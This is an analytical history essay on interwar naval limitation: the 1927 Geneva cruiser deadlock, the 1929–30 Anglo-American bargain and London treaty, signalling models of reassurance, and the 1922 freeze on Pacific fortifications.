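President Calvin Coolidge called the conference to extend the 5:5:3 ratio from battleships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. All three navies were building cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the 1922 treaty allowed. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) reports that in 1926 Britain had eleven 10,000-ton cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two.

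The Admiralty wanted many small cruisers. It reckoned it needed at least 45 to protect trade. About twelve of these would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, which left roughly one for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. It wanted another 25 to sail with the battle fleet, five for every three battleships, for a total of 70. By the same method, it calculated 47 for the United States and 21 for Japan. Because numbers mattered more to it than the strength of each ship, the Admiralty proposed to restrict the 10,000-ton type and limit all other new cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The smaller type was also about £730,000 cheaper to build, according to Hansard (1927).

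The US Navy wanted fewer, bigger cruisers because it had few bases abroad and its ships had to make long voyages. It also worried about Britain's merchant fleet. Time's *International Cruiser Crux* reported that the American delegation thought the British limits would turn more than forty fast British steamers into potential cruisers. An armed liner might be a match for a small cruiser with 6-inch guns, but hardly for a large one with 8-inch guns. The Americans therefore proposed to limit only total tonnage and let each navy choose the size of its ships. They suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan.

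The highest American figure would have allowed Britain 40 cruisers of 7,500 tons or 30 of 10,000. Britain sought 15 large cruisers and 55 smaller ones, about 600,000 tons in all, though it had only about 380,000 tons built or under construction. If the Americans had matched that total, both navies would have grown much larger under an agreement meant to limit them.

Japan proposed that each power stop at its existing strength plus the ships in its current programme. Its delegates hoped to raise Japan's ratio to the other two navies from 60 to 70 per cent but avoided saying so at the start, as Szudarek explains in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (2014).

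The British case had weak points. In the First World War the threat of starvation had come from submarines, which Britain fought mainly with destroyers. Britain had also laid down fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns since 1922, so the Americans could reasonably wonder why it now wanted to restrict them. The Admiralty had a good answer to the second point, which was that if a treaty limited only total tonnage, no navy would want ships weaker than its rivals', and the largest permitted type would become the standard.

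### What six weeks of talks revealed

The Americans arrived believing that Britain had already accepted equality in cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, their chief naval delegate, had visited Lord Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, in 1926 and reported that Beatty "unequivocally agreed" to apply the Washington ratios to every class of ship. According to Szudarek, however, the Admiralty had reserved the question of how many cruisers Britain needed. The Americans also remembered that Arthur Balfour had accepted 450,000 tons for smaller warships in 1921, but he had meant only those that sailed with the battle fleet.

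Talks before the conference could have corrected both mistakes, but the State Department thought them unnecessary and the British preferred to avoid them. William Bridgeman, the navy minister and leader of the British delegation, planned to surprise the Americans. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin forbade Lord Cecil, the other chief delegate, to tell them about the British proposals. Even the British ambassador in Washington learned of the claim to 70 cruisers from the press and other diplomats.

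The British delegates stated the number behind closed doors on 28 June, to the Americans' dismay. Bridgeman then told the press that Britain did not dispute the American claim to parity, and that the United States could build as many cruisers as it thought necessary. Some of his colleagues privately disagreed. Winston Churchill, the chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to the Cabinet on 29 June that there could "really be no parity between a Power whose navy is its life" and one whose navy was for prestige. After the Cabinet met on 4 July, Leo Amery, by then the dominions minister, wrote in his diary that Churchill and Beatty had wanted to explain away Bridgeman's statement by implying that if the Americans built as many cruisers as Britain, Britain would have to build more. Amery thought this might be true but would be "a fatal thing to say now". The Americans suspected that Britain did not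 really accept equality, which was true of at least part of the Cabinet.

Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, wrote to Cecil the next day that if the United States built as many cruisers as Britain for the sake of prestige, Japan would raise its own claim, and Britain's 70 would no longer be enough. Chamberlain understood the security dilemma but admitted that he had no settled view on how to escape it.

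On 5 July Jones offered to raise the limit to 400,000 tons, provided that the United States could have 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons. Bridgeman complained that Britain would have to accept weaker firepower or give up ships it needed to protect its food supplies. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, later told the British ambassador that he had never heard of Jones's proposal. Hall concludes that Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, had failed to report it. But Szudarek points out that Gibson forwarded it in a telegram of 5 July, which is in the published American documents. Kellogg may have overlooked the telegram or been less than candid. Chamberlain could not know which, and he began to fear that Washington had never received a fair account of the British position.

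The delegates also had to decide whether to believe what they heard. On 19 July, a month into the talks, Gibson telegraphed that Bridgeman still seemed reluctant to accept that the Americans and Japanese were stating their governments' real positions. Gibson thought Bridgeman expected both to give way if the concession could be suitably disguised. He asked Washington to state plainly that it insisted on a total only slightly above what Britain already had in service and under construction, and on the right to mount 8-inch guns.

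By then Bridgeman and the Japanese had worked out a compromise that gave Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each for cruisers and destroyers combined and Japan 325,000, with extra tonnage for old ships. Britain would have had twelve large cruisers and Japan eight. The Cabinet called Bridgeman and Cecil home, and Beatty rejected the scheme. The government then announced that it could not accept numerical equality as a permanent principle. The revised offer that the two ministers took back to Geneva still included at least 426,000 tons of cruisers by American reckoning, and it limited new small cruisers to 6-inch guns. Kellogg called it "even worse" than the compromise with Japan.

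In the last days of the conference, Allen Dulles, the American delegation's legal adviser, suggested a consultation clause. It would have let any party that felt threatened by another's shipbuilding recall the conference and, if that failed, end the treaty on a year's notice. Cecil wanted to accept the clause with an amendment about 8-inch guns and threatened to resign if the Cabinet would not give way. On 3 August the Cabinet rejected the clause as too weak a guarantee. Ministers already knew what the Americans wanted to build, so a right to another meeting was worth little to them. Cecil resigned soon afterwards.

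The delegates agreed on some limits for destroyers and submarines, where their plans clashed less. On cruisers, the conference reduced uncertainty, as institutionalists argue meetings should, but this did not make restraint safer. The mistakes about Beatty and Balfour had made an agreement look easier than it was. Once the delegates had corrected those mistakes, each government had better reason to expect unwelcome building by the other.

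### How much did the arrangements matter?

Hall also blames poor preparation, the dominance of naval officers, the absence of France and Italy, and the press. Cuthbert Headlam, a junior minister at the Admiralty, wrote in his diary on 4 July that the mistake was to have gone into the conference without preliminary talks. Such talks would have spared both governments some public embarrassment, but they would have revealed the same claim to 70 cruisers.

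The admirals had too much influence over the negotiations. Coolidge and Kellogg had hoped to send Charles Evans Hughes, who had dominated the Washington conference, but they did not think he could attend and knew of nobody else to invite, according to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State. Jones and his British counterpart, Admiral Frederick Field, largely controlled the technical committee. But Bridgeman told his colleagues that Field and the naval staff at Geneva fully accepted the July compromise with Japan. Opposition to it came from London, where Beatty had the support of Churchill, a civilian who preferred a breakdown of the talks to a bad treaty.

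France and Italy stayed away because they refused to limit navies separately from armies and air forces, and Italy also wanted parity with France. Their absence removed two possible mediators and gave the Americans a reason to put off discussing smaller battleships, each of which would have saved Britain about £1 million. With that saving, the Cabinet might have conceded more on cruisers.

William Shearer, a lobbyist paid by American shipbuilders, gave journalists in Geneva material opposing a treaty. Hall thinks it is impossible to measure how much press reports contributed to the conference's breakdown. American newspapers would probably have attacked a British claim to 70 cruisers even without Shearer's help.

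### From Geneva to the American cruiser act

In February 1927 Ronald Campbell of the Foreign Office predicted that if the conference failed, the case for American building would be "unassailable". After it failed, the chairman of the House naval committee proposed 71 new ships at a cost of $740 million. The House reduced this to fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier and passed the bill in March 1928.

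On 13 April the US Navy's war planners wrote in their annual estimate of the situation that relations with Britain had deteriorated because of the Geneva conference. They urged the navy to refine its plans for war with Britain, with Japan and with both together. Their statement about Geneva is stronger evidence of distrust than the plans, which prove little because navies prepare for many unlikely wars.

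Chamberlain then made matters worse. To break a deadlock in the League of Nations disarmament talks, Britain and France agreed in July 1928 to propose limits only on cruisers with guns above 6 inches and on submarines above 600 tons. In return, Britain stopped opposing France's wish to exclude trained army reservists from any limit on troops. The plan would have restricted the cruisers the Americans wanted while leaving Britain free to build any number with smaller guns.

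Chamberlain announced the agreement on 30 July but did not publish its terms, and his note to Washington apparently left out the part about reservists. Many Americans suspected a wider naval alliance. In September William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* published a leaked French letter about the deal and joined the attack on it. Britain's secrecy alarmed the Americans, as its openly stated aims had done at Geneva.

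British critics were almost as harsh. In a private letter that November, Cecil wrote that the government's policy had achieved "the almost impossible result" of uniting American, Italian and German opinion against it, along with much of the interested British public.

The Senate passed the cruiser bill on 5 February 1929 by 68 votes to 12. Supporters of a big navy had tried to authorise ten cruisers even before Geneva, so the conference was not the only cause. But Coolidge, who had resisted new cruisers before the conference, now urged the Senate to approve fifteen. The vote also undercut Churchill's June 1927 prediction that the cost would keep the United States from catching up soon.

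### The repair of 1929

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929. In April Gibson proposed on his behalf a "yardstick", a formula for comparing ships by age, size and guns, so that two different fleets could count as equal. Gibson told Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office that the formula was ready in the president's safe, but it did not exist.

The US Navy's General Board doubted that any formula could measure fighting value. In July Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, suggested a formula that, by Hall's calculation, made an 8,100-ton cruiser equal to 9,000 tons of smaller cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers. The Board rejected it.

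Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in June and negotiated with the American ambassador, Charles Dawes. They agreed that diplomats should settle the principles before naval experts worked out the details. They also put off the old quarrel over Britain's right to stop neutral ships in wartime. In July MacDonald halted work on two cruisers, and Hoover slowed three.

These gestures did not settle how many cruisers Britain should have. At the end of July MacDonald proposed 60. Stimson replied that this was hardly different from the British position at Geneva and offered no hope of agreement. On 8 August MacDonald lowered the figure to 50. He had started from the fleet Britain would have in 1936, when the Washington limits could expire, rather than from the number of ships the trade routes might need in a war. Without replacements, the total would have fallen to 49. By September his plan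 was for 15 large cruisers and 35 smaller ones, or 339,000 tons.

The General Board wanted to match that tonnage with 21 large cruisers, ten existing smaller ones and eight new smaller ones. On 11 September Hoover called the admirals to the White House and made them apply a rough yardstick. Allowing for the age of the British ships reduced the eight new cruisers to five, and allowing for gun calibre as well reduced them to four. The Board objected to the last reduction, and Stimson agreed with it on five, for a total of 315,000 tons.

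Hall calls the yardstick a public relations exercise, a way of justifying a settlement rather than a basis for one. This seems right, but the exercise was useful because it let Hoover accept 24,000 tons less than Britain while still claiming parity.

The two governments now differed only over whether the United States should have 21 large cruisers or 18. MacDonald worried mainly about Japan, which wanted 70 per cent of the American number. If the Americans built 23, as Stimson had first suggested, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain. If they built 18, Japan could claim about 13.

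In October 1929 MacDonald visited Hoover at the president's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia, where Hoover hinted that he might accept eighteen heavy cruisers. Hoover also proposed to exempt food ships from blockade. Maurice Hankey, the British cabinet secretary, wrote in his diary that the proposal "looked like a plant". London objected, and Hoover reluctantly left it out of the public statement. Crowds and newspapers, unaware of the disagreement, celebrated the visit as a triumph of Anglo-American friendship.

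### The London bargain

The London conference opened on 21 January 1930. The treaty that followed in April set these limits on cruisers, in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The United States could have eighteen large cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. As a concession to Japan, the Americans agreed to delay their last three.

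Article 18 kept something like the yardstick. For each of those last three large cruisers that the United States gave up, it could build 15,166 tons of smaller ones, so one ton of large cruiser counted as about a ton and a half of small cruiser. If the United States gave up all three, its cruiser total would rise to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's.

France and Italy attended the conference but did not accept these tonnage limits, because France would not concede parity to Italy. Andrade records in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that the American Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9.

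### Why the second attempt worked

The slump cannot explain the bargain between Britain and the United States. MacDonald offered to accept a limit of fifty cruisers in August 1929, and Hoover hinted in early October, weeks before the Wall Street crash, that he would accept eighteen large ones. The slump may have helped with ratification, and in Tokyo, where the government was already committed to saving money.

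French and Italian participation explains little either, since the three largest navies agreed on cruisers in 1930 without the other two.

Civilian control explains more, since diplomats set the terms in 1929 and Hoover pushed the General Board further than it wanted to go. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found that civilian leaders usually began arms limitation between the wars. But Churchill was a civilian too, so it also mattered which civilians held office. Baldwin's government had softened its position before it lost power. Chamberlain spoke publicly of naval equality in January 1929, and Baldwin welcomed the idea of meeting Hoover. But nothing in Hall's account suggests that their government would have settled for fifty cruisers.

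In 1927, newspapers reported the British claim to 70 cruisers, which made it hard for the British to back down. In 1929, preparatory talks let the British and American governments disagree in private. Stimson rejected 60 cruisers by telegram, and MacDonald offered a lower number within ten days, but this worked only because he was willing to accept fewer.

A realist would credit American naval building. Once Congress had authorised fifteen cruisers, Britain could no longer assume the United States would let its claim to parity lapse, and a treaty was cheaper than an arms race. The timing fits this explanation, although Hall gives no direct evidence that the cruiser act changed MacDonald's mind.

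Andrade concludes that disarmament is more likely to succeed when the tensions between nations are less fundamental. Britain and the United States had no deep quarrel in either year, but that was not enough for the 1927 conference to succeed. The Geneva talks cleared up a misunderstanding but also exposed a conflict of interest. After that, more talks could help only if one side changed what it wanted, as Britain did when it reduced its claim from seventy cruisers to fifty.

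## When restraint is a believable signal

At Geneva in 1927, William Bridgeman told reporters that Britain did not dispute the American claim to parity, and the Americans doubted him. He could have said the same whether or not the Cabinet agreed. In 1921, Charles Evans Hughes had gone further, offering to destroy fifteen American capital ships under construction. How much Britain and Japan could reasonably conclude from that offer depends on whether a hostile American government would have made it too.

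### Reassurance, deterrence and promises

Reassurance is action that makes a rival less likely to believe that a state intends to attack or expand. Deterrence aims to make the rival believe that the state would fight back more readily. A state may deter a rival by starting to build a battleship and reassure it by scrapping one.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that governments have opposite reasons to lie in reassurance and in bargaining. A government wants to seem friendlier than it is when reassuring a rival, but more stubborn than it is when bargaining over a dispute. Reassurance and bargaining often go together, because a threat is useless unless the other side believes it will be left alone if it complies.

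The American offer combined restraint with a threat, since the alternative Harding had in mind was a building race. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to prove his honest intentions to the American public and guarantee support in Congress if European powers balked. The threat also protected him from looking weak. Weisiger (2024) writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments today fear rivals will demand political concessions if they seem too eager for arms control. But the threat also made Harding's offer less reassuring.

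A government can easily promise peace without meaning it. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take. What matters is how much the act would harm a state that is lying about its intentions. Ideally, it would not harm an honest state.

### Kydd's model

In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model in which two states that distrust each other can still find such an act. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with these payoffs:

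| Outcome for a state | Security-seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The security-seeker ranks the outcomes as in a Stag Hunt, and the expansionist as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. They play two rounds, and each sees what the other did in the first before choosing in the second. The first-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, which measures the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

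Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is a security-seeker, and that expansionists never cooperate. In a single round, a security-seeker would expect a payoff of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 from cooperating and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from defecting, so it would defect. With two rounds, it may risk cooperating in the first to make cooperation safe in the second. Suppose everyone expects security-seekers to cooperate in the first round and expansionists to defect.

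- A security-seeker that cooperates expects −0.4α in the first round and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the second, when it cooperates only with a state that has also cooperated. If it defects, the other takes it for an expansionist, so it expects 0.2α and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better when α is below two thirds.
- An expansionist that defects expects 0.2 × 2α = 0.4α and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects 0.2α − 0.8α = −0.6α in the first round, and 0.4 in the second from exploiting a partner that now trusts it. Pretending is not worth it when α is above 0.4.

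Between 0.4 and two thirds, only security-seekers cooperate in the first round, so they can recognise each other. Below that range, an expansionist can also cooperate to pass as a security-seeker, and above it, cooperating is too risky even for a security-seeker. If *t*, the initial belief that the other state is a security-seeker, is below one half, the range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Kydd's main result is that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other at the start.

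Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, reply that states are rarely in that range, because an act that would hurt an expansionist usually endangers a peaceful state as well. A navy that scraps ships to reassure one rival is also weaker against all the others. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If the initial belief is 10 per cent instead of 20, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and no real government knows its rival's payoffs well enough to aim for so narrow a range.

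Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory experiment. As the model predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, pairs of peaceful players still often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made cooperation harder. Cabinets have more to lose than laboratory players, so they are probably no more willing to risk cooperating.

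The political scientist Charles Glaser adds that the kind of arms a state buys matters as well as the amount. A state that wants only security can buy weapons that are good for defense but poor for attack. Yoder accepts this but thinks it seldom helps much. Other states must be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and if the defensive weapons are also more efficient, many expansionist states will buy them too.

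Glaser's test was hard to apply to battleships, because the same ship could protect a coast or bombard one. A ship's range would have been a better clue to its purpose, but the treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which excluded fuel, so it gave navies no reason to prefer short-range ships. The freeze on Pacific bases came closer to the kind of restraint Glaser had in mind.

### How far should a signature change a belief?

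Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is seeking only security. The rival then signs a treaty that security-seekers would sign 90 per cent of the time and expansionists 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 are security-seekers, of whom 36 sign. The other 60 are expansionists, of whom 36 also sign. Half of the signatories are security-seekers, so the official should raise the estimate only from 40 to 50 per cent.

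If the terms are so unattractive to expansionists that only 10 per cent of them sign, the signatories are 36 security-seekers and 6 expansionists. The belief that a signatory is a security-seeker should then rise to 36/42, or about 86 per cent. This increase comes entirely from expansionists declining to sign, since security-seekers are no more likely to sign than before.

Refusing to sign can reveal more about a state than signing does. Under the first treaty, 4 security-seekers and 24 expansionists refuse, so a refusal should lower the belief that a state is a security-seeker from 40 to about 14 per cent. This gives an expansionist another reason to sign a treaty that requires little sacrifice.

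The result also depends on the official's initial belief. If that belief is 10 per cent, a signature on the first treaty raises it to only 14 per cent, and a signature on the second raises it no higher than 50 per cent.

People may differ more than this formula suggests. *Price of Peace* reports two survey experiments on how Americans viewed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Those who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals divided opinion further. A concession could therefore please a foreign ministry without changing the naval staff's views.

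### What Hughes offered to scrap

The proposed tonnages below come from the American plan in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The final totals come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), which takes them from a 1968 study by Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi.

| | New ships (proposed) | Older ships (proposed) | Total proposed (tons) | Finally given up (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
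| United States | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 845,740 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 ships, 289,100 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons | 448,928 | 415,000 |

The United States gave up the most, and nearly three quarters of the tonnage it offered was new. That month, The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported that some of the unfinished American ships were already 60 to 80 per cent complete.

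By scrapping these ships, the United States gave up the chance to complete them for only the remaining construction cost. The $330 million it had already spent was not part of the sacrifice, because that money was gone whether or not the navy finished them. As an invented example, suppose a battleship costs $40 million and is 70 per cent complete. Scrapping it saves $12 million, while cancelling an identical ship that has not been started saves the full $40 million. An expansionist who values another battleship at $25 million would finish the first and cancel the second. A security-seeker whose rivals are also stopping might value it at only $8 million, and would give up both. Abandoning a nearly finished ship is therefore better evidence of peaceful aims than abandoning a plan.

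By this standard, much of the tonnage in the table is weak evidence. Britain had not laid the keels of its four new ships, and it had already scrapped some of the nineteen older ones listed. Japan had done no more than gather materials for two of its seven new ships. It refused to give up the *Mutsu*, the ship closest to completion, as the reasoning about costs would lead us to expect from either type of state.

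Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the other side, since otherwise an expansionist would sign it for its own advantage. Whether the American offer passes this test depends on which fleets are used for comparison. Hughes's ratio favoured the United States relative to the fleets of 1921, but it favoured the other powers relative to the fleets that governments were planning. Hughes offered Britain equality and Japan 60 per cent. On the Admiralty's forecast for 1924, continued building would have left Britain far behind the United States and Japan with about 44 per cent of the American number of modern ships. If the United States would really have completed its programme, the offer was a substantial concession.

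But an expansionist might have liked the bargain too. It saved money, and Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that politics in all three countries was already moving in the same direction. If Congress would not have paid to finish the ships, Hughes gave up much less than he appeared to.

The offer also carried less risk than a unilateral gesture. Hughes told the conference that no power should have to make such sacrifices alone, and the other navies had to scrap ships in return. Harding (1922), in *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties*, called the agreements "new manifestations of the sincerity of our own intentions", but also said that his government had been unwilling to reduce its arms until it had new guarantees of peace. This was sensible, but the United States had taken care not to depend on its rivals' goodwill.

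Japan's signature was even weaker evidence. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American commentary from April of that year, called the outcome an "unprecedented naval victory" for Japan and dismissed the argument over the ratio as "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective. The commentator was plainly hostile, but anyone who believed that Japan had gained control of its own waters could soundly infer that an expansionist Japan would have been glad to sign. Yoder adds that a state whose power is growing has a special reason to behave well for a time, because early aggression would provoke stronger states to stop its rise. A Japan that meant to expand in ten years' time would also have wanted to halt American building in 1922.

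The American offer probably fell somewhere between the two cases in the calculation, and Japan's signature close to the weaker one.

### Japan's withdrawals from Shandong and Siberia

Japan also agreed to give up territory, which might have been better evidence of its aims. In 1914 its troops had taken the port of Qingdao, in the Chinese province of Shandong, from Germany. They then occupied the railway inland, which, according to Bertrand Russell's *The Problem of China*, gave Japan control of the whole province. In February 1922 Japan agreed to return the port and withdraw the troops. China was to buy the railway with fifteen-year notes and employ a Japanese traffic manager until it had paid. Japan handed over the port that December.

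Harding assured the Senate that every concession at the conference had been made "without pressure or constraint", but he was trying to win votes for the treaties. *The U.S. Stops the March to War* describes Japan as obliged to give up Shandong and Siberia. If Japan was obliged to withdraw, the withdrawals are evidence of American bargaining power rather than of Japanese intentions.

The record supports part of each account. Hattori (2021), in *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922*, shows that the Japanese cabinet tried to keep both questions off the agenda. But it had sought direct talks with China on Shandong since January 1920, and the Beijing government had refused. Japan was evidently ready to settle before the conference, though not in front of the other powers and perhaps not on the same terms.

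Japan sent troops to Siberia in 1918 as part of an Allied intervention in the Russian civil war, and kept them there after its allies left. In January 1922 it told the delegates in Washington that it was willing to withdraw and had no designs on Russian territory, but it did not act on this promise until several months later. The delegates spent only part of one session on the subject, according to Willoughby's *China at the Conference* (1922). Star (Christchurch)'s *Japan and Siberia* (1922) reported that Russian factions in Washington mocked the pledge as insincere, while American officials expected Japan to honour it. Both groups had heard the same words, so they must have disagreed largely because of what they already believed.

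The British government told the UK Parliament that it was confident Japan would keep its word, but on 1 May a minister told Parliament that he knew of no steps by Japan to withdraw. Nine days later, Austen Chamberlain blamed the delay on the collapse of talks at Dairen (UK Parliament, 1922). Japan had been negotiating there with the Far Eastern Republic, a state that Moscow had set up in eastern Siberia. That summer Hughes, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, noted that Japan had announced its intention to leave "at least" the Maritime Province, the region around Vladivostok. The last Japanese troops left Vladivostok in October.

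Japan had kept its promise, and the Americans who had trusted it were right. But the expedition was expensive and had achieved little, so an expansionist government might also have ended it. Japan also held the northern half of Sakhalin, an island with oil and coal, until 1925.

Japan gave up nothing comparable in southern Manchuria, where it had a railway and other rights under treaties with China. The cabinet had instructed its delegates not to discuss the railway, and Hattori concludes that the other powers in effect accepted these interests. Yoder describes a general difficulty with reassurance, which is that others cannot easily tell whether a state that makes a concession has modest aims or simply cares less about what it gives up. The men who made the promises of 1922 may have been sincere. Shidehara Kijūrō, who had given the pledge on Siberia, was foreign minister in 1931 when the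 army began seizing Manchuria without the cabinet's authority. But observers who had watched Japan leave Shandong and Vladivostok in 1922 had learned very little about what it would do to keep Manchuria.

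## The freeze on Pacific bases as reassurance

Japan's navy planned for a war in which the American fleet crossed the Pacific, and no American promise or concession could rule out that war for the next twenty years. Article XIX of the 1922 treaty, the non-fortification clause, offered Japan reassurance that did not depend on American intentions, because it restricted the harbours the fleet would have needed on its way west.

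### What the article froze

The United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed to keep their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific as they stood on 6 February 1922. France and Italy did not take part in this agreement. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, no government could establish a new base or fortification in the listed places, add to the facilities for repairing and maintaining warships, or strengthen the coast defences. Governments could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment, as navies normally did in peacetime.

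| | Frozen | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and other Pacific islands | Hawaii; islands near the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; island possessions in the Pacific east of 110° east | Singapore; islands near Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand |
| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores | The home islands |

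The freeze also covered most Pacific islands that the three might acquire later. The article does not mention Singapore, which was exempt because it lies west of the line, at about 104° east.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study distinguishes limits on weapons from demilitarization, in which governments withdraw forces and weapons from a zone where they might clash. Article XIX was a mild version of demilitarization, since no government had to remove its existing guns or anything else. It applied only to works on shore, so ships, troops and floating docks could come and go.

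### Katō's price for the ratio

Katō Tomosaburō raised the idea of a freeze on Pacific bases with Arthur Balfour on 1 December 1921, when the Japanese were still resisting the 60 per cent ratio. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting of American officials at which one of them read out the minutes of the talks that followed. Katō said he believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent and asked how he could justify 60 to his own people. He said news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, so it would help him if the United States agreed not to add to its works at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima as they were. He warned that even with such an agreement he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 per cent.

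Charles Evans Hughes thought Americans would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested, as a personal idea, that the United States and Japan should each notify the other before fortifying a Pacific island, and that the notified country could then leave the whole naval agreement. This would have protected Japan less than a freeze, because if the Americans had begun a base at Guam, Japan could have answered only by resuming a building race it could not afford. Hughes then accepted the principle of a freeze, which did not cover Hawaii, on condition that it was mutual and that Japan accepted the Four-Power Treaty and the American naval plan.

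The governments then argued over which islands belonged to Japan proper. In mid-January, a cable from Tokyo on Papers Past reported that the Japanese cabinet would insist on counting the Bonins and the Ryukyus as part of the mainland, which would have exempted them from the freeze. By 24 January, according to Papers Past's *World Problems*, Article XIX was the only article not yet drafted, and Takahashi and Shidehara were urging acceptance of the British and American view for fear that the whole naval agreement would collapse. The final text lists both island groups among the places covered by the freeze.

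Japan gave up something real under the freeze. In March 1922 its consul-general in Sydney announced that Japan was stopping work on fortifications in the Bonins and Oshima, as the Press reported in *Pacific Fortifications* (1922).

### Why distance mattered

According to the American naval commentary of April 1922, reproduced by Teaching American History, Hawaii is 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is another 1,523 miles beyond Guam. It puts both Guam and the Philippines less than 1,400 miles from the main naval bases in Japan.

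A fleet that had to return to Hawaii for fuel could operate only about 2,000 miles west of it, some 1,300 miles short of Guam. If Guam had a defended harbour with fuel, the fleet needed only enough for a one-way voyage of 3,300 miles, which the commentator thought it could easily make. From Guam it could protect the Philippines or cut Japan's sea routes to the south.

The fleet would have needed docks as well as fuel, and a battleship damaged off Luzon would have had to go back to Hawaii or further to find one. In September 1922, American war planners estimated that supplying the fleet on its crossing would take 35 per cent of the country's merchant ships and all of its tankers, as William Braisted reports in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

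A calculation using invented loss rates shows why Katō might prefer a freeze to a better ratio. Suppose the American fleet has a strength of 100 and would lose 15 per cent of this on the way if it had a good western base, or 35 per cent if it had none. With the 70 per cent ratio and American bases, Japan would meet a fleet of 85 with one of 70, or 82 per cent of the enemy's strength. With the 60 per cent ratio and no American bases, it would meet a fleet of 65 with one of 60, or 92 per cent. Katō seems to have reasoned in this way. Sadao Asada, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, writes that Katō considered American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important than haggling over fleet ratios.

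The freeze also kept Japan from turning the Bonins or the Kuriles into major bases for a campaign further east. Asada concludes that the treaty made an offensive war across the Pacific strategically infeasible for either navy.

### Reassurance that does not require trust

Unlike a costly signal, the freeze could reassure Japan without changing Japanese beliefs about American intentions. Suppose a Japanese planner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States will attack, and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then 20 per cent. If the lack of bases cuts an attack's chance of success to 20 per cent, the overall danger falls to 8 per cent, though the planner trusts the Americans no more than before. To achieve the same result, a signal would have to lower the planner's estimate of the chance of an attack from 40 to 16 per cent.

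A freeze of this kind has two advantages over a signal. It offers some protection against a later government with different aims, since a major base takes years to build. It can also make a rival much safer even when the other country gives up something it hardly wanted.

The drawback is that the same facilities can serve both attack and defence. Hughes tried to distinguish a naval base, which might be offensive, from fortifications meant only for defence. A treaty could in principle have banned docks and fuel depots at Guam while allowing guns to protect the island. But the naval commentator argued that naval stores and strong defences at Guam would be enough for the American fleet to advance there, and that the United States could build the rest of the base early in the war. If so, guns that defended Guam against Japan would also have protected the harbour for use in an American offensive.

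### The Philippines and Japan's local superiority

The commentator mainly complained that the treaty amounted to "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East". The Japanese fleet could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and the United States would need about three years to regain a base in the region.

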